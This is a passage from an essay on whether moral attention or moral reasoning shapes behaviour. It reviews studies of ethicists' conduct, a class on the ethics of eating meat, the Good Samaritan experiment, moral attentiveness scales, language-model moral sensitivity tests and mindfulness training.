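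A second team repeated the survey with 417 German-speaking professors and again found that ethicists didn't behave better overall, according to Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us?* (2019). In *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013) see such results as a challenge to the view that explicit reasoning has much power to change how people act. Schwitzgebel has since suggested that most people aim to be about as good as those around them. Such a person can conclude that eating meat is wrong and still eat it because her colleagues do.

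There are other explanations. People may go into ethics because they find morality puzzling, and might have behaved worse if they had studied something else. Much of the work is also theoretical, and studying whether moral facts exist isn't practice for a difficult conversation with a brother. Schwitzgebel and Rust accept that they measured what was convenient. They didn't find out, for example, whether ethicists speak more gently to their children, which a defender of moral perception would say is the kind of behaviour to study.

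### A class on eating meat

Comparing professors can't show how people would respond to being taught an ethical argument they hadn't heard. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel reviewed the few studies of this and found no sign that ethics classes changed behaviour, but the research was too limited to support a conclusion. He then ran an experiment with two philosophers who disagreed with him about the likely result. One was Peter Singer, whose book *Animal Liberation* has persuaded many readers to become vegetarians.

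*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) divided 1,332 students at a Californian university into two groups. One group read an article arguing that eating meat from factory farms is wrong, and discussed it for 50 minutes. The other did the same with an article by Singer arguing that people should give to charity the money they spend on luxuries. Both groups could also watch a short video. Singer and Cokelet expected the first group to buy less meat afterwards, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change.

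Schwitzgebel was wrong. The team obtained receipts for 13,642 campus purchases by 495 of the students. Before the class, 52 per cent of both groups' larger purchases (at least $4.99) contained meat. Afterwards the figure was still 52 per cent for students who had discussed charity, but it fell to 45 per cent for those who had discussed meat. Opinions changed too, with 43 per cent of the meat group agreeing that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group.

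The study's results were mixed. The researchers also gave students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, and in both groups only 10 per cent of those who used one chose a meal without meat or fish. Singer's article seems to have had either no effect or the opposite of the intended one. Students who had read it were slightly less inclined than the others to say they would avoid spending a lot on luxuries. Giving up luxuries is a much bigger sacrifice than buying a cheese sandwich instead of a burger, and the researchers suggest that some students may have resented the challenge or realised how much they would have to give up.

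In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2021), the same team repeated the lesson with 730 students and again found that they bought less meat. Half the students also saw a film with footage from factory farms. The film made no detectable difference to how many thought eating factory-farmed meat was wrong, so the reading and discussion seem to have been enough to change opinions.

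It's still unclear which part of the lesson worked. All the teaching assistants who led the first discussions of meat were vegetarians, and some told their students so. Scientific American reports that Schwitzgebel suspects this kind of social influence mattered most and rational argument least, while his co-authors give more credit to reason. The psychologist Nina Strohminger told the magazine that she wanted the effect to be real but couldn't rule out that some unknown difference between the groups explained it. She added that another nudge might reverse the effect.

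The experiment doesn't settle whether reasoning or perception changed the students' behavior, either. The argument they read has premises and a conclusion, but it also describes how farm animals live. A student who gave up burgers may have followed the argument, or she may have thought for the first time about the animal she was eating. Murdoch would say that in the second case she had learned to attend. The results do show that a single lesson containing an argument can change what people do, at least when the change is easy and they face the choice every day.

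### Seminary students in a hurry

The most famous evidence about noticing comes from an experiment John Darley and Daniel Batson published in 1973. They asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and give a short talk. Some were to talk about jobs for seminary graduates, and others about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps an injured man after two religious officials have passed him by. On the way, each student passed a man working for the researchers, who was slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

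Darley and Batson told some students that they had time to spare, some that they were expected now, and some that they were already late. Of those with time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 45 per cent of those who were just on time and 10 per cent of those who were late. Students who were about to speak on the Good Samaritan helped more often than the others, 53 per cent against 29, but with only 40 students Darley and Batson couldn't rule out chance. One critic argued that they were too quick to dismiss that difference. The groups were very small, and the 10 per cent was one student out of ten.

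This experiment may be better evidence about attention than about character, though people often cite it to show that character hardly matters. A student who was thinking about his talk and watching the clock might not have taken in that the man needed help, and Darley and Batson thought this was true of some of the students. But others arrived looking anxious and seemed well aware of the man. They had promised to help the researcher waiting for them, so they were torn between two people. In a later experiment, Batson and other colleagues found that hurried students were much less likely to stop if they believed their taking part mattered to the researcher.

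In terms of Rest's four components, hurry can interfere with sensitivity or create a conflict of motives, and we can't tell from the 10 per cent figure which of these happened. Practising attention would help only a student who hadn't noticed. A student who was torn needed to see that the talk could wait, which means comparing what is at stake but hardly requires arithmetic.

A 1975 experiment by Kenneth Mathews and Lance Canon gives clearer evidence about noticing. A man dropped some books in the street, sometimes with his arm in a plaster cast. When the street was quiet, 80 per cent of passers-by helped if he had the cast. When a loud lawnmower was running nearby, only 15 per cent did. The noise may have put people in a bad mood or made them want to get away, but it also nearly eliminated the difference that the cast made, which suggests that many people didn't notice the clearest sign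 that he needed help.

### Measuring moral attentiveness

Noise and hurry affect everybody, but some people may be more attentive than others to begin with. In 2008 the business ethics researcher Scott Reynolds published a questionnaire to measure what he called moral attentiveness, meaning how much a person habitually notices and thinks about the moral side of her experiences. People rate how well each of its 12 statements describes them. Some statements are about perception, such as how often the person runs into ethical dilemmas, and the rest are about reflection, such as how often she thinks about the ethics of her decisions.

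Reynolds tested the scale in five studies with undergraduates, business students and managers. People with higher scores recalled and reported more morally relevant behaviour, both their own and other people's, and were more likely to recognise a moral issue. Their scores were also related to how ethically they behaved. This supports the idea that attentiveness matters for conduct, but the correlation doesn't show that paying attention made anyone behave better, because people who already care about being good have a reason to look out for moral problems.

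The scale also depends on people knowing how attentive they are. Morton's professor, Ruth, who hurt her students without finding out, might rate herself highly. The kind person in McDowell's account might score low, because she sees that a friend needs company and visits without thinking of it as an ethical matter. The expert in the Dreyfus brothers' model, who rarely experiences a dilemma, might also score low. The scale measures something closer to a habit of thinking in moral terms than to what Weil and Murdoch meant by attention.

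Researchers can test noticing and reasoning separately more easily in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because they can give the same model hundreds of cases. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (*Discerning What Matters*, 2025) tested six models released in 2024 and early 2025. On short, tidy cases, human judges rated all six at least as highly as members of the public, both at picking out the morally relevant facts and at reasoning about them. When the relevant facts were mixed with irrelevant details, three of the models did worse than the public at picking them out, but none did worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. That suggests a model can be weak at noticing without being weak at reasoning, although the study wasn't designed to measure how closely the two abilities are related. Newer models seem to have lost this weakness. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (*A Scalable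 Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, 2026) gave eight models from early 2026 a thousand cases and found that they listed much the same relevant facts with or without distractions, though a model that always gave vague answers could also pass this test. Models' decisions may be less steady than the facts they list. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, 2026) found that irrelevant unpleasant stories made three small models from 2024 and 2025 choose worse actions. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (*Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, 2026) tested nine leading models, and in one case rewording a dilemma changed how often a model chose an action by 99 percentage points. So a model may be able to list the right facts and still decide erratically, but these studies used different models and tasks, and none of them shows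 that people can be good at noticing and bad at reasoning, or the reverse.

### Whether training attention helps

If attention makes people better, training it should make them kinder. The closest thing to a test is research on mindfulness, the practice of attending to present experience without judging it. In a 2013 study by Paul Condon and his colleagues, each participant took the last free chair in a laboratory waiting room, and then a woman on crutches came in, wincing. Half of the people who had just finished an eight-week meditation course gave up their seat, compared with 16 per cent of those on the waiting list for the course. But only 39 people took part, and those on the waiting list had no class to attend in the meantime, so the company of a weekly class might explain some of the difference.

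Other experiments have found that mindfulness can make people less helpful. Andrew Hafenbrack and his colleagues reported in 2022 that people who meditated on their breathing felt less guilty about things they had done wrong and were less willing to make amends. This makes sense if guilt sometimes prompts people to make amends, since a man who calmly watches his remorse pass may never apologise. In 2021 Michael Poulin and his colleagues found that a short mindfulness exercise made people less willing to volunteer for a charity if they thought of themselves mainly as individuals, but more willing if they thought of themselves mainly in terms of their relationships.

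Reviews of meditation trials don't give a clear answer. In 2018 Ute Kreplin and her colleagues combined the results of randomised trials and found moderate improvements in compassion and empathy but none in aggression or prejudice. Compassion increased only in studies where one of the study's authors had taught the meditation, which suggests that the teacher's enthusiasm, or the participants' wish to please, was partly responsible. A more favourable 2020 analysis by Daniel Berry and his colleagues found that mindfulness training made people more likely to help someone in distress, even without ethical teaching, but found no reliable increase in generosity with money.

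Most of these courses train people to attend to their own breath and body, whereas Weil and Murdoch wanted people to attend to someone else. A large German project compared several kinds of training over months and reported in 2018 that compassion training made people more altruistic, while training in attention to the breath and body did not. The compassion training included regular conversations in which one person talked about something difficult or something they were grateful for while a partner listened without interrupting. Those conversations are fairly close to asking another person what they are going through, but people who volunteer for months of mental training, as these participants did, may be unusually ready to listen.
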